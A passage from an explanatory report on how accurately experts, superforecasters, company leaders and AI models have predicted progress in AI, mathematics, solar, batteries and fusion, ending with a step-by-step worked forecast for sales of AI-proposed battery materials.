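| Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024, in tons | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 | Too optimistic |

Green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost 1.7 times what superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what experts expected. The two groups' forecasts for carbon capture were 32 and 60 times too high. The carbon capture industry is small and depends on a few plants, so one delay can make a forecast badly wrong. Stratos, a Texas plant designed to capture 500,000 tons a year, was due to open in late 2024 but did not.

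In every row, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. This made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the settled questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the tournament gives no general reason to prefer one to the other. It suggests that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when the field is moving quickly.

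Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions favored these rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

Taking the median of the group's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large improvement, though it still did not beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels out errors when some forecasters guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting AI to improve slowly.

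### Scoring the mathematics question

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The middle half of the panel's answers fell between 3 and 20 percent, and a tenth were above 44.5 percent.

A year later AI had solved two. OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes solution in September 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean code, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes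 solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The score here depends on whether we judge the forecast by what AI achieved or by how the question will resolve. The prize rules described earlier make a No for 2027 almost certain.

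| Forecast for 2027 | Score for what AI achieved | Score if the question resolves No |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Dan Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Mayland will therefore get an almost perfect score even though the event happened more than a year before the deadline. He can't be faulted for this, since he was forecasting the rules as written, and his 40 percent for 2030 was twice the experts' median. But LEAP's record is a better guide to how well people predict AI if this question is counted as a large underestimate.

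The 2030 version is less certain than the proofs make it seem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview, Mayland notes that seven years passed between publication of the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and the announcement that it qualified for the prize. The same delay this time would last until 2033. The Clay Mathematics Institute also expects that turning the Riemann proof into "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and it treats broad acceptance as a consequence of that understanding. A reasonable forecast for the 2030 version is now well above the experts' 20 percent, but not close to 100.

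Other forecasts of the same kind also underestimated the speed of progress. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 in mid-2026, though from only 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI to work independently and the result to be published in a journal, so the Riemann proof may not resolve it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035.

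Two larger groups of Metaculus users came closer, at least indirectly. In early 2025 they gave a 58 percent chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem before 2028 (Metaculus, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*). That November they gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next one (isinlor 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). Multiplying the two gives about 22 percent, twice the LEAP figure. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions at different times.

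### Todd's scorecard

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and has since graded his own and other people's forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
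|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
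| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

All five were too slow. Todd did make one forecast that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026. Forecasters who expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth and employment by now were right.

One of Todd's explanations is that he had treated a rise in test scores from 2 to 4 percent as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Forecasters who extrapolate test scores can allow for this by converting each score to odds (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) and assuming that the odds grow by a constant factor.

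Extrapolation can give very different answers depending on the method and on whether the forecaster counts a single new model as part of the trend. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 40.7 percent a year later. Adding the same number of points each year would give 70 percent by September 2026. Multiplying the odds by the same factor each year would give 91 percent, close to the actual 94. But OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24 percent in December 2024. If the forecast starts from that score, the odds method gives only 55 percent.

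### When AI forecasts were about right

Forecasts made only a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a math test, the forecast was 40 percent and the outcome was 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the outcome was 72.6. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

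Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025, marking 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These predictions cover business and politics as well as what AI can do, so they show how hard it is to predict specific events even when the general direction is clear.

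Recent forecasts underestimated AI progress most when they looked several years ahead or were made just before progress in mathematics sped up. Assuming that every AI forecast is too slow would have made the one-year forecasts for 2025 less accurate.

### Company leaders' promises

Leaders of AI companies have tended to err in the other direction, but often by months rather than decades. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year or a year and a half, which meant by July 2026. The problem turned out to be Navier-Stokes. The Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news of a solution in September 2026 (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026), about two months after Hassabis's window closed, although the solution came from OpenAI. In June 2025, about 15 months before the announcement, the institute's own president had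 said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems.

Predictions of new technologies are harder to score. In July 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he would be shocked if its model Grok had not discovered useful new technologies by the end of 2026. He added that it might discover new physics that year. With less than a month left in 2026, no well-known technology has come from Grok, so the first claim will probably count as too optimistic.

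The claim about physics depends on what "new physics" means. Anthropic's *Field Notes* (2026) describes a result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists had long assumed that a certain class of gluon interactions had zero strength in the simplest approximation. Human researchers worked out small cases by hand, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the results and guessed a general formula, and another OpenAI model proved it. The interactions turned out to have nonzero strength under particular conditions. This is a new result in physics, but it follows from equations that physicists already accepted, and Grok had no part in it. A forecasting question that required a new particle or law would still resolve No.

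Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a safer prediction in June 2025. He said that 2026 would probably bring systems that can find novel insights. He was right, because AI systems produced new results in mathematics that year.

The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger counts one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its list probably exaggerates how often AI leaders are wrong. Todd suggests, less harshly, that events the leaders expected within 6 months took 6 to 18 months. None of the five settled predictions required a company to make and sell a new material.

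### Solar panels and batteries

Forecasts of solar costs were far too pessimistic for years. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year, which adds up to an 80 percent reduction over ten years, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

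Forecasts of how much solar the world would build were no better. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency expected 244 by 2030. The world passed that in 2016.

Meng, Way and colleagues compared earlier expert forecasts of 2019 costs with forecasts from two simple rules for the same six energy technologies (*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, 2021). One rule assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and the other that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. The rules were generally more accurate than the experts, but almost all the forecasts underestimated progress. The experts' ranges were also usually too narrow.

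Forecasts of battery prices have been both too high and too low. In 2012 the consultancy McKinsey expected a car battery pack to cost about $200 per kilowatt-hour by 2020. That was nearly 50 percent too high, as the average in BloombergNEF's 2020 survey was $137. BloombergNEF itself then forecast about $101 for 2023, but the average that year was $139. Battery prices had risen in 2022, after demand for lithium grew faster than mines could supply it.

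### New materials that did not arrive

Solar costs fell faster than forecast, but solid-state batteries are taking longer than companies planned. In 2017 Toyota planned to sell cars with solid-state batteries in the early 2020s. It later moved the date to 2027 or 2028, roughly doubling the original wait. Volkswagen and its partner QuantumScape said in 2018 that they wanted a production line by 2025, and QuantumScape is still trying to reach mass production. The American carmaker Fisker aimed for about 2023 and gave up on the technology in 2021.

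These companies were predicting a product that nobody yet knew how to mass-produce. Manufacturing experience can't lower prices until production starts, which explains how forecasters can underestimate progress in ordinary lithium-ion batteries and overestimate it in solid-state ones.

No one can score the Materials Genome Initiative's 2011 goal, because it lacked the baseline discussed earlier. A company or government that promises to halve development time should publish the average time for a fixed list of earlier materials, so outsiders can repeat the measurement later.

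Forecasts about LK-99 were wrong for only a few weeks. In July 2023 a group in South Korea reported that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen superconducts at room temperature. Videos of fragments partly floating above magnets spread online, and one theoretical paper found promising electronic features. In early August traders on some markets briefly put the chance of successful replication near 50 percent. By the middle of the month several laboratories had found no superconductivity. A copper sulfide impurity explained the sudden drop in the material's resistance, and ordinary magnetism explained the floating.

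People updated too far on the early evidence. A trader who began with a 1 percent chance, which is generous given how many earlier claims had failed, would need evidence 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach 50 percent. A video of a half-floating fragment is much weaker evidence than that, since ordinary magnetic materials can do the same. Even evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true would justify only 9 percent. The markets did correct quickly, because laboratories could make the compound in days.

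### Fusion schedules

Fusion's record of meeting forecast dates is more mixed than its reputation for lateness suggests. The last column of the table shows the actual wait divided by the planned wait. For unfinished projects, it shows the lowest ratio still possible, except for ITER, where it shows the ratio if the current schedule holds.

| Project | Start of wait | Original target | Outcome | Actual ÷ planned |
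|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET, build the machine | 1978 | 1983 | 1983 | 1.0 |
| Wendelstein 7-X, a German stellarator, build the machine | 1996 | 2006 | 2015 | 1.9 |
| NIF, build the laser | 1997 | About 2003 | 2009 | About 2 |
| NIF, reach ignition | Early 2009 | September 2012 | December 2022 | 3.9 |
| ITER, begin operating | 2006 | 2016 | Now planned for 2034 | 2.8 |
| SPARC, begin operating | 2021 | 2025 | Unfinished in late November 2026 | At least 1.2 |
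| Helion, generate net electricity | 2021 | 2024 | Not yet shown | At least 1.6 |

All but one of these forecasts were too optimistic. The exception was JET, which finished on time, so delay isn't inevitable. But JET was a larger version of a type of machine that physicists had built before.

The longest delay relative to plan came from physics rather than construction. Simulations had predicted that NIF would ignite its fuel within a few years of the laser's completion. In the first experiments, small flaws in the capsules and uneven compression cooled the fuel, which released far less energy than predicted. Physicists then needed a decade of changes to the capsules and laser pulses to reach ignition. NIF had some of the best simulations in the world, so a digital twin may not speed up a new reactor as much as hoped.

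Some promised machines are never built. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it could build a prototype of a truck-sized fusion reactor in five years and a usable reactor in ten. It later dropped the project. An unfinished project has no ratio of actual to planned time, so the table leaves out such projects and has the survivorship bias described earlier.

### Forecasts made by AI models

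If people make systematic errors, an AI system that has read more of the literature might forecast better. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on CUSP, which covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, including 375 in materials science. They asked the models whether each advance would happen, which method would achieve it, and when it would become public.

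The models were good at choosing the method. GPT-5.4, the best of them, picked the right one of four options 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But it was right only 49 percent of the time about whether an advance would happen, less than the 57 percent it would have scored by always answering No. Materials science was the worst field, with an average of 46 percent.

Part of the difficulty comes from the questions, because the team made examples with the answer No by altering real findings. In one pair, a drug tested in mice either did or did not strengthen the effect of a painkiller. Even a forecaster who understood the field well might not be able to tell which version would be published. On 100 events in AI research, people scored 73 percent and the older model GPT-4o scored 52.5 percent. However, the people answered after the events had happened, and some may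 have half-remembered the results despite instructions to skip anything they recognized.

All six models dated advances too late, with median errors from 4 months to more than 2 years. The test included only advances that had already happened by March 2026, so it can't show that science moves faster than AI expects. Suppose each advance is equally likely to arrive in 2025, 2026, 2027 or 2028. A perfect forecaster would give the end of 2026 as the median, but would look about a year and a half late on average if the test included only the advances that arrived in 2025.

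A rule that gave every event the same average date beat all six models, though the models did not have that average to work from. Wu, Lu and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident about whether advances would happen, and that their timing predictions clustered on a few dates. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact scores are out of date. Before using a current model, a forecaster could ask it for probabilities on questions that will be settled within months, including some about advances that fail to happen, and check its record.

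### Why the errors differ

Software can improve through a very large number of attempts, because a developer can test a change within hours. A successful model can then run on thousands of computers at once. The compute used for training also grows quickly, by a factor of four to five each year according to Epoch AI. People tend to imagine growth as a straight line, so their error grows with the length of the forecast.

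Mass-produced goods improve through repetition too, but each round needs material and factory time. Engineers make millions of nearly identical cells and gradually waste less. This is called an experience curve, and it has the form

cost = starting cost × (1 − *L*)ⁿ

where *L* is the share by which cost falls with each doubling of total production and *n* is the number of doublings. Solar has an *L* of roughly 20 percent, and total installed capacity rose about 18-fold between 2010 and 2020, or 4.2 doublings. The formula gives a 61 percent fall in cost. The actual fall was 80 percent, and the average projection was 23. Much of the experts' error therefore came from underestimating how many panels the world would buy.

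People building a large machine get almost no chance to repeat the work, and they learn from mistakes they can't undo. The slowest part holds up the whole project. If ten essential parts each have a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, and the delays are independent, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. The announced date also often assumes that nothing will go wrong, because people who quote a later date may not get funding.

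### A correction for each kind of forecast

**Software.** The median forecast for when AI would reach gold-level performance at the mathematics olympiad was 2035 among the tournament's superforecasters and 2030 among its experts. AI reached it in 2025, so the actual wait of 3 years was between a quarter and two-fifths of the expected one. Most forecasters expected AI to reach the 3-hour software milestone 16 months after August 2025, but it took 8. The one-year forecasts for 2025 needed little correction. As with CUSP, we can score only the milestones that arrived early, so the true average error must be smaller. A reasonable correction is to halve independent experts' forecasts of waits longer than two years and leave shorter ones unchanged. Company leaders' forecasts need lengthening instead, with a wait of six months becoming about a year.

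To predict the price of a mass-produced good, a forecaster should use an experience curve with a realistic estimate of sales rather than an expert's guess at the price. The two battery forecasts suggest a range from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5. The actual price was 0.69 times McKinsey's figure and 1.38 times BloombergNEF's, so that range would have included it in both cases. The curve applies only once factories are making the product in volume. Before that, as with solid-state batteries, a better starting point is to double the company's announced wait and include a substantial chance that the product never arrives.

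The four completed waits in the fusion table took 1.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 3.9 times as long as planned. The median is about 2, so forecasters should double the remaining time for a large one-off machine, with a range from 1 to 4 times. If the machine is near completion, the correction to its construction date should be smaller, because most of the possible surprises have already happened. The date of its first ambitious physics result may still need the full correction.

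Many forecasts come as a probability by a deadline instead of a date. If the chance of success is the same each year, halving the expected wait changes a probability *p* to

1 − (1 − *p*)²

and doubling it changes *p* to

1 − √(1 − *p*)

The first formula raises LEAP's 10 percent forecast on the mathematics question to 19 percent, which would have been better but still far too low. The second lowers a 60 percent chance that a fusion machine meets its deadline to 37 percent. Assuming a constant yearly chance is crude for a construction project, which has almost no chance of finishing in its first year.

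The corrections for software and machines point in opposite directions but rarely cancel out. Suppose an independent expert expects AI to perfect a reactor's design in 4 years and the builders expect to need 6 more. Halving the design estimate and doubling the construction estimate changes the total from 10 years to 2 + 12 = 14, because construction gains 6 years and design loses only 2.

### How few cases there are

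These corrections rest on very little evidence. The software correction comes from a few results between 2022 and 2026, all from the same period of rapid growth, so they are closer to one case than to several. If that growth slowed, halving the wait would make forecasts worse. The cost correction relies on solar panels and batteries, which people study largely because they succeeded. Green hydrogen is an example of what can happen when a product doesn't sell as expected.

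The large-machine group has four completed waits, two of them at the same laser, so removing one can change the results a lot. Without NIF's ignition, the median would still be 1.9, but the upper end of the range would fall from about 4 to 2.

None of these forecasts covered an AI-proposed material through to wide use, so nobody knows which correction fits that case best. The next large set of results will come in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will resolve the tournament's longer-term questions, including those on green hydrogen costs, carbon capture, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. The results will show whether the same forecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology over eight years, or only expected progress too early.

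## A worked forecast, step by step

This example is a forecast of the year when manufacturers will have sold a total of at least 1 gigawatt-hour of batteries containing an electrolyte or electrode material that a machine-learning model was the first to propose. The probabilities, ranges of years and scenario weights below are illustrative judgments that readers can replace with their own.

### Step 1: Fix the question and check that it is still open

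For a sale to count, the company must name the material and show a dated record of the model proposing it. An outside test must also find an improvement of at least 10 percent in lifetime, capacity or cold-weather power. The sales must happen by the deadline, but the evidence can arrive up to a year later.

One gigawatt-hour is a low threshold. HKEXnews' *行業概覽*, the industry chapter of a draft prospectus, puts world shipments of lithium-ion batteries at 1,944.6 gigawatt-hours in 2025, so one gigawatt-hour is about four and a half hours of world output. Zhitong Finance's *EVtank* (2026) puts 2025 electrolyte shipments at 2.402 million tons, which works out to about 1,235 tons per gigawatt-hour of batteries. If an additive makes up 1 percent of the electrolyte, a gigawatt-hour of batteries would need only about 12 tons of it, less than a truckload.

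SES AI, which has AI-discovered electrolytes in commercial pilots, says its batteries are the first to contain such materials. Its published figures don't include a gigawatt-hour of these batteries. On its year-end call, the company said its UZ Energy business had sold almost a gigawatt-hour of storage hardware, but these were mostly ordinary lithium-ion cells. Its drone cells won't reach the gigawatt-hour threshold soon either, since a million 10-amp-hour cells hold only about 0.04 gigawatt-hours.

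Another manufacturer may have passed 1 gigawatt-hour without announcing it, since companies often keep their ingredients secret. The question requires a public record, so it stays open until somebody publishes one. If that happens, a forecaster should raise the threshold to 10 gigawatt-hours and start again.

### Step 2: Count the candidates

| Latest milestone | Candidates | Number |
|---|---|---|
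| Fourth | SES AI electrolytes that cell makers want at commercial scale | 3 |
| Third | Other SES AI electrolytes in customer tests | 3 |
| Second | Electrolyte molecules and solid conductors tested in laboratories | 10 |
| First | Proposed materials that laboratories will follow up | 40 |

The top row comes from an SES AI call transcript on Intrinsic Alpha. The company says cell makers asked for three of its electrolytes, one for grid batteries in cold places, one for phones and one for electric cars. Placing them at the fourth milestone is generous, because the evidence that they last comes from the company itself. SES AI's *Introducing Six AI-Discovered Material Breakthroughs Across Multiple Applications* describes all six electrolytes as "ready for mass production" but gives no sales volumes.

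Five of the ten candidates at the second milestone come from a search of about a million molecules in PubChem, a public chemical database. DeepModeling (2026) reports that the search produced 353 candidates and that five representative ones worked in high-voltage cells with a lithium-metal electrode. Most customers buy a different kind of cell, so these molecules have not yet reached the third milestone. The other five are lithium conductors from the Berkeley glovebox.

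The count leaves out the sodium-lithium compound from Microsoft's search. Science News Explores' *Artificial intelligence helped design a new type of battery* presents it as the basis of a new battery, but the compound conducts ions too poorly to compete.

The short lists hold another 373 candidates: 348 from PubChem, 20 Microsoft finalists that the laboratory did not try to make, and five porous metal oxides described in SMM's *AI discovers new material that could transform batteries* (2025). A computer could quickly double that number without making a useful battery any more likely, so the forecast includes only the 40 candidates, from these lists or later ones, that laboratories might follow up.

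### Step 3: Give each candidate a chance and a range of years

| Latest milestone | Chance of passing the next one | Chance of reaching 1 GWh | Years from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 25% | 25% | 0.5–4.5 |
| Third | 40% | 10% | 1.5–7.5 |
| Second | 25% | 2.5% | 3–13 |
| First | 20% | 0.5% | 4–16 |

The third column is the product of the chances of all the remaining steps. For example, an electrolyte at the third milestone has a 40 percent chance of reaching the fourth and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of reaching 1 gigawatt-hour, so its entry is 10 percent.

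The 25 percent for the last step is well below the 72 percent that Scott and colleagues' experts gave for getting from manufacturing trials to first use. It is lower because a gigawatt-hour is much more than a first use, and because some buyers will refuse to name the material.

The last step can be quick once a large manufacturer wants the material. According to HKEXnews, shipments of solid-state cells and cells that mix solid and liquid electrolyte grew from about 0.4 gigawatt-hours in 2022 to 6.0 in 2025. At a steady growth rate, they would have passed 1 gigawatt-hour after about a year. Just Auto's *CATL unveils six minute EV battery* reports that the Chinese company CATL has brought its sodium-ion battery to gigawatt-hour scale. Factory capacity shouldn't be an obstacle for a liquid electrolyte, since supplying 1 gigawatt-hour of cells would take only 4 percent of the yearly output planned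 for the Kentucky electrolyte plant that Lewis describes.

For simplicity, the forecast spreads each candidate's possible arrival dates evenly over its range. By the end of 2028, two years from now, an electrolyte at the fourth milestone will be 1.5 years into its four-year range. Its chance of having arrived is therefore 1.5/4 × 25 percent, or 9.4 percent. That chance rises to 21.9 percent by the end of 2030 and 25 percent by the end of 2035.

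### Step 4: Combine the chances

If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is one candidate's chance of arriving by the deadline. The three electrolytes at the fourth milestone give 1 − 0.906³, or about 26 percent, by the end of 2028. Including all 56 candidates gives 27 percent by 2028, 59 percent by 2030 and 76 percent by 2035.

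These figures are too high because the candidates are not independent. The six most advanced ones come from the same company, the same software and the same plan for manufacturing. They also depend on the same bank account. AutoTechInsight's *SES AI reports $5.1 million in Q2 2026 revenue, reaffirms 2026 forecast* gives a quarterly net loss of $17.8 million and about $163 million in available funds. If the funds fell by the size of that loss each quarter, they would run out in late 2028. (A loss is not the same as cash spent, so this is only a rough guide.)

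If three candidates each have a 25 percent chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 percent. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 25 percent. The actual chance is probably between the two.

One way to allow for this is to assume a 50 percent chance that SES AI stays in business and its test results hold up. If both happen, each of its six candidates is twice as likely to succeed as in the table above; otherwise, all six fail. Each candidate's overall chance is unchanged, but the chance of at least one success by 2030, counting the other candidates too, falls from 59 to 45 percent.

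### Step 5: Apply the correction from past forecasts

The ranges of years rely heavily on what a company says about its own products. Past promises about new batteries suggest doubling such waits, so the range for the fourth milestone goes from 0.5 to 4.5 years to 1 to 9 years, and the other ranges double too. The correction doesn't change the chance that a candidate eventually succeeds, because step 3 already allows for products that never arrive. With the longer waits, the forecast for 2030 falls to 24 percent.

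### Step 6: Blend in a faster scenario

So far the forecast assumes that later development takes about as long as it has in the past. In a second scenario, AI also speeds up testing and engineering. It halves the corrected waits and doubles the chance of success for candidates at the first two milestones. Laboratories also follow up 100 proposed materials instead of 40.

This scenario has some support. CleanTechnica's *CATL Wins World Economic Forum’s MINDS Award for AI-Driven Next-Generation Battery Design* (2026) describes a CATL platform that combines physical models with machine learning to predict how a cell will behave before anyone builds it. CATL already has the factories, so it could use these predictions quickly. SES AI's chief executive, Qichao Hu, told Nam that software agents and automated laboratories could shorten battery development "from years to weeks" and let one product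 manager replace a large team.

Weeks may be too optimistic for Hu's own example, which is extending a battery's life at -20 degrees Celsius from 6,000 charging cycles to 8,000. Even at two hours per cycle, testing all 8,000 cycles would take 22 months, unless the customer accepted a prediction from the early cycles. *Accelerating the Battery Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in battery development, finds AI promising in parts of cell manufacturing but limited at forecasting the reliability of the whole process. It attributes these limits to scattered data and models that don't transfer well between settings.

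A weight of 40 percent for the faster scenario seems reasonable. The blended forecast for 2030 is then 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 46, or about 33 percent.

| Chance of at least one success by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent candidates | 27% | 59% | 76% |
| With SES AI's shared risk | 24% | 45% | 58% |
| With the waits also doubled | 9% | 24% | 48% |
| Faster scenario | 24% | 46% | 74% |
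| **Blend of the last two rows, 60/40** | **15%** | **33%** | **58%** |

The blended chance passes 50 percent during 2033, so the median date is 2033. There is a 25 percent chance that one of these candidates succeeds by early 2030, and about a 25 percent chance that none ever does.

### Step 7: Find the inputs that matter

A forecaster can see which judgments deserve more research by changing one at a time and recalculating the forecast. The table does this for the 2030 forecast of 33 percent. The waits in the faster scenario are always half the corrected waits, so they change whenever the correction does.

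| Input | Lower-forecast value | Higher-forecast value | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to the waits | 3 times as long | No correction | 22–55% |
| Chance of passing the last step | 10% | 40% | 17–42% |
| Chance that SES AI's circumstances turn out well | 30% | 70% | 26–37% |
| Weight of the faster scenario | 20% | 60% | 29–37% |
| Number of proposed materials followed up | A tenth as many | Ten times as many | 33% |

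The two inputs that matter most are the correction to the waits and the chance of passing the last step. Neither depends mainly on how capable AI becomes. A forecaster could best use an extra week by finding out how long earlier electrolyte additives took to get from customer tests to large orders, and how many never reached that stage.

The number of proposed materials doesn't affect the 2030 forecast because none of them could arrive that soon. Ten times as many would raise the 2035 forecast from 58 to 71 percent. But that calculation treats the additional materials as independent, which repeats the error in step 4. If one model proposed them all, they could share the same flaw.

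### Step 8: Update on news

Suppose that in 2027 a large cell maker names an AI-proposed electrolyte and signs a binding contract for 2,500 tons, enough for about 2 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The forecaster thinks such an announcement had a 40 percent chance of happening that year if the answer for 2030 will be Yes, and a 5 percent chance if it will be No. The likelihood ratio is 40/5, or 8.

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the old odds of 33 to 67 by this ratio gives new odds of 264 to 67, or an 80 percent chance. The remaining 20 percent allows for a canceled contract, a failed outside test or a record that doesn't show that the model proposed the material first.

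A year without such an announcement is also evidence. The chance of such a year is 60 percent if the answer is Yes and 95 percent if it is No, a ratio of 0.63, so the forecast would fall from 33 to 24 percent. People often update on announcements but forget to update when an expected one doesn't come.

SES AI's December letter of intent for up to 2 million cells should barely change the forecast. If they are 10-amp-hour cells, the full order would total less than 0.08 gigawatt-hours. The forecast was also made after the letter was announced and already accounts for it, so updating on it would count it twice.

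### What to watch in each field

| | Brings the date forward | Pushes the date back |
|---|---|---|
| **Batteries** | A named buyer commits to a minimum quantity of an AI-proposed material | Pilot customers return to their old electrolyte, or a new ingredient causes a recall |
| **Solar cells** | An AI-proposed absorber loses less than 1 percent of its output in a year outdoors at several sites | Tandem panels of any kind lose 3 percent or more a year outdoors |
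| **Superconductors** | Two laboratories confirm that an AI-proposed material superconducts above 39 K at ordinary pressure | An accepted theory of the copper oxides sets a limit far below room temperature |
| **Fusion** | SPARC passes a Q of 1 in far fewer pulses than its team predicted without AI | A damaged magnet or an unexpected loss of heat stops SPARC for a year |

Some prominent news will be weak evidence about AI's contribution. SMM's *CATL's Solid-State Battery Layout* reports that CATL plans to make small batches of all-solid-state batteries in 2027. Meeting that date would be good news for solid-state batteries, but it should change this forecast only if CATL shows that an AI model proposed one of the materials.

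SES AI's revenue could mislead in a similar way. According to AutoTechInsight, the company still expected $30 million to $35 million for 2026 when it reported its second-quarter results. To reach the lower figure, it needs $18.2 million in the second half, about one and a half times its first-half revenue. Sales of ordinary storage systems could supply all of that, so a forecaster should look for the revenue from materials alone.

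### When the target may not exist

The formula in step 4 does not work for a room-temperature superconductor, because all the candidates will fail if no such material can exist. As in the earlier superconductor forecast, the forecaster has to multiply the chance that such a material can exist by the chance of finding it if it can.

Suppose the chance of finding the material, if it exists, is 1 percent a year in the slower scenario and 5 percent in the faster one. Over the nine years to the end of 2035, the chance of finding it is then 8.6 percent in the slower scenario and 37 percent in the faster one. Weighting the slower scenario at 60 percent and the faster at 40 percent gives 20 percent. If the material has a 50 percent chance of existing, the forecast is 10 percent. Giving all the weight to the faster scenario would raise the forecast only to 18 percent.

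### When everything depends on one machine

A fusion plant needs every essential part to work, so the forecaster multiplies the parts' chances of success. The battery forecast multiplies the candidates' chances of failure because only one of them has to succeed.

For CFS's planned ARC plant to deliver power by the end of 2035, SPARC has to perform well enough to justify building it, CFS has to finish the plant in time, and the plant has to run reliably. If the chances of these steps are 80, 50 and 60 percent, each assuming the previous step succeeds, the chance of delivering power by then is 24 percent. A forecaster should estimate the chance of finishing in time by adding up the durations of the stages on the critical path and then applying the correction for large machines.

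The original formula becomes useful again if rival companies are building different machines. If a second project had a 10 percent chance of delivering power, the chance that at least one would succeed would rise to 1 − 0.76 × 0.90, or 32 percent. This assumes the projects are independent, which they would not be if both depended on the same scarce fuel or the same supplier of superconducting tape.
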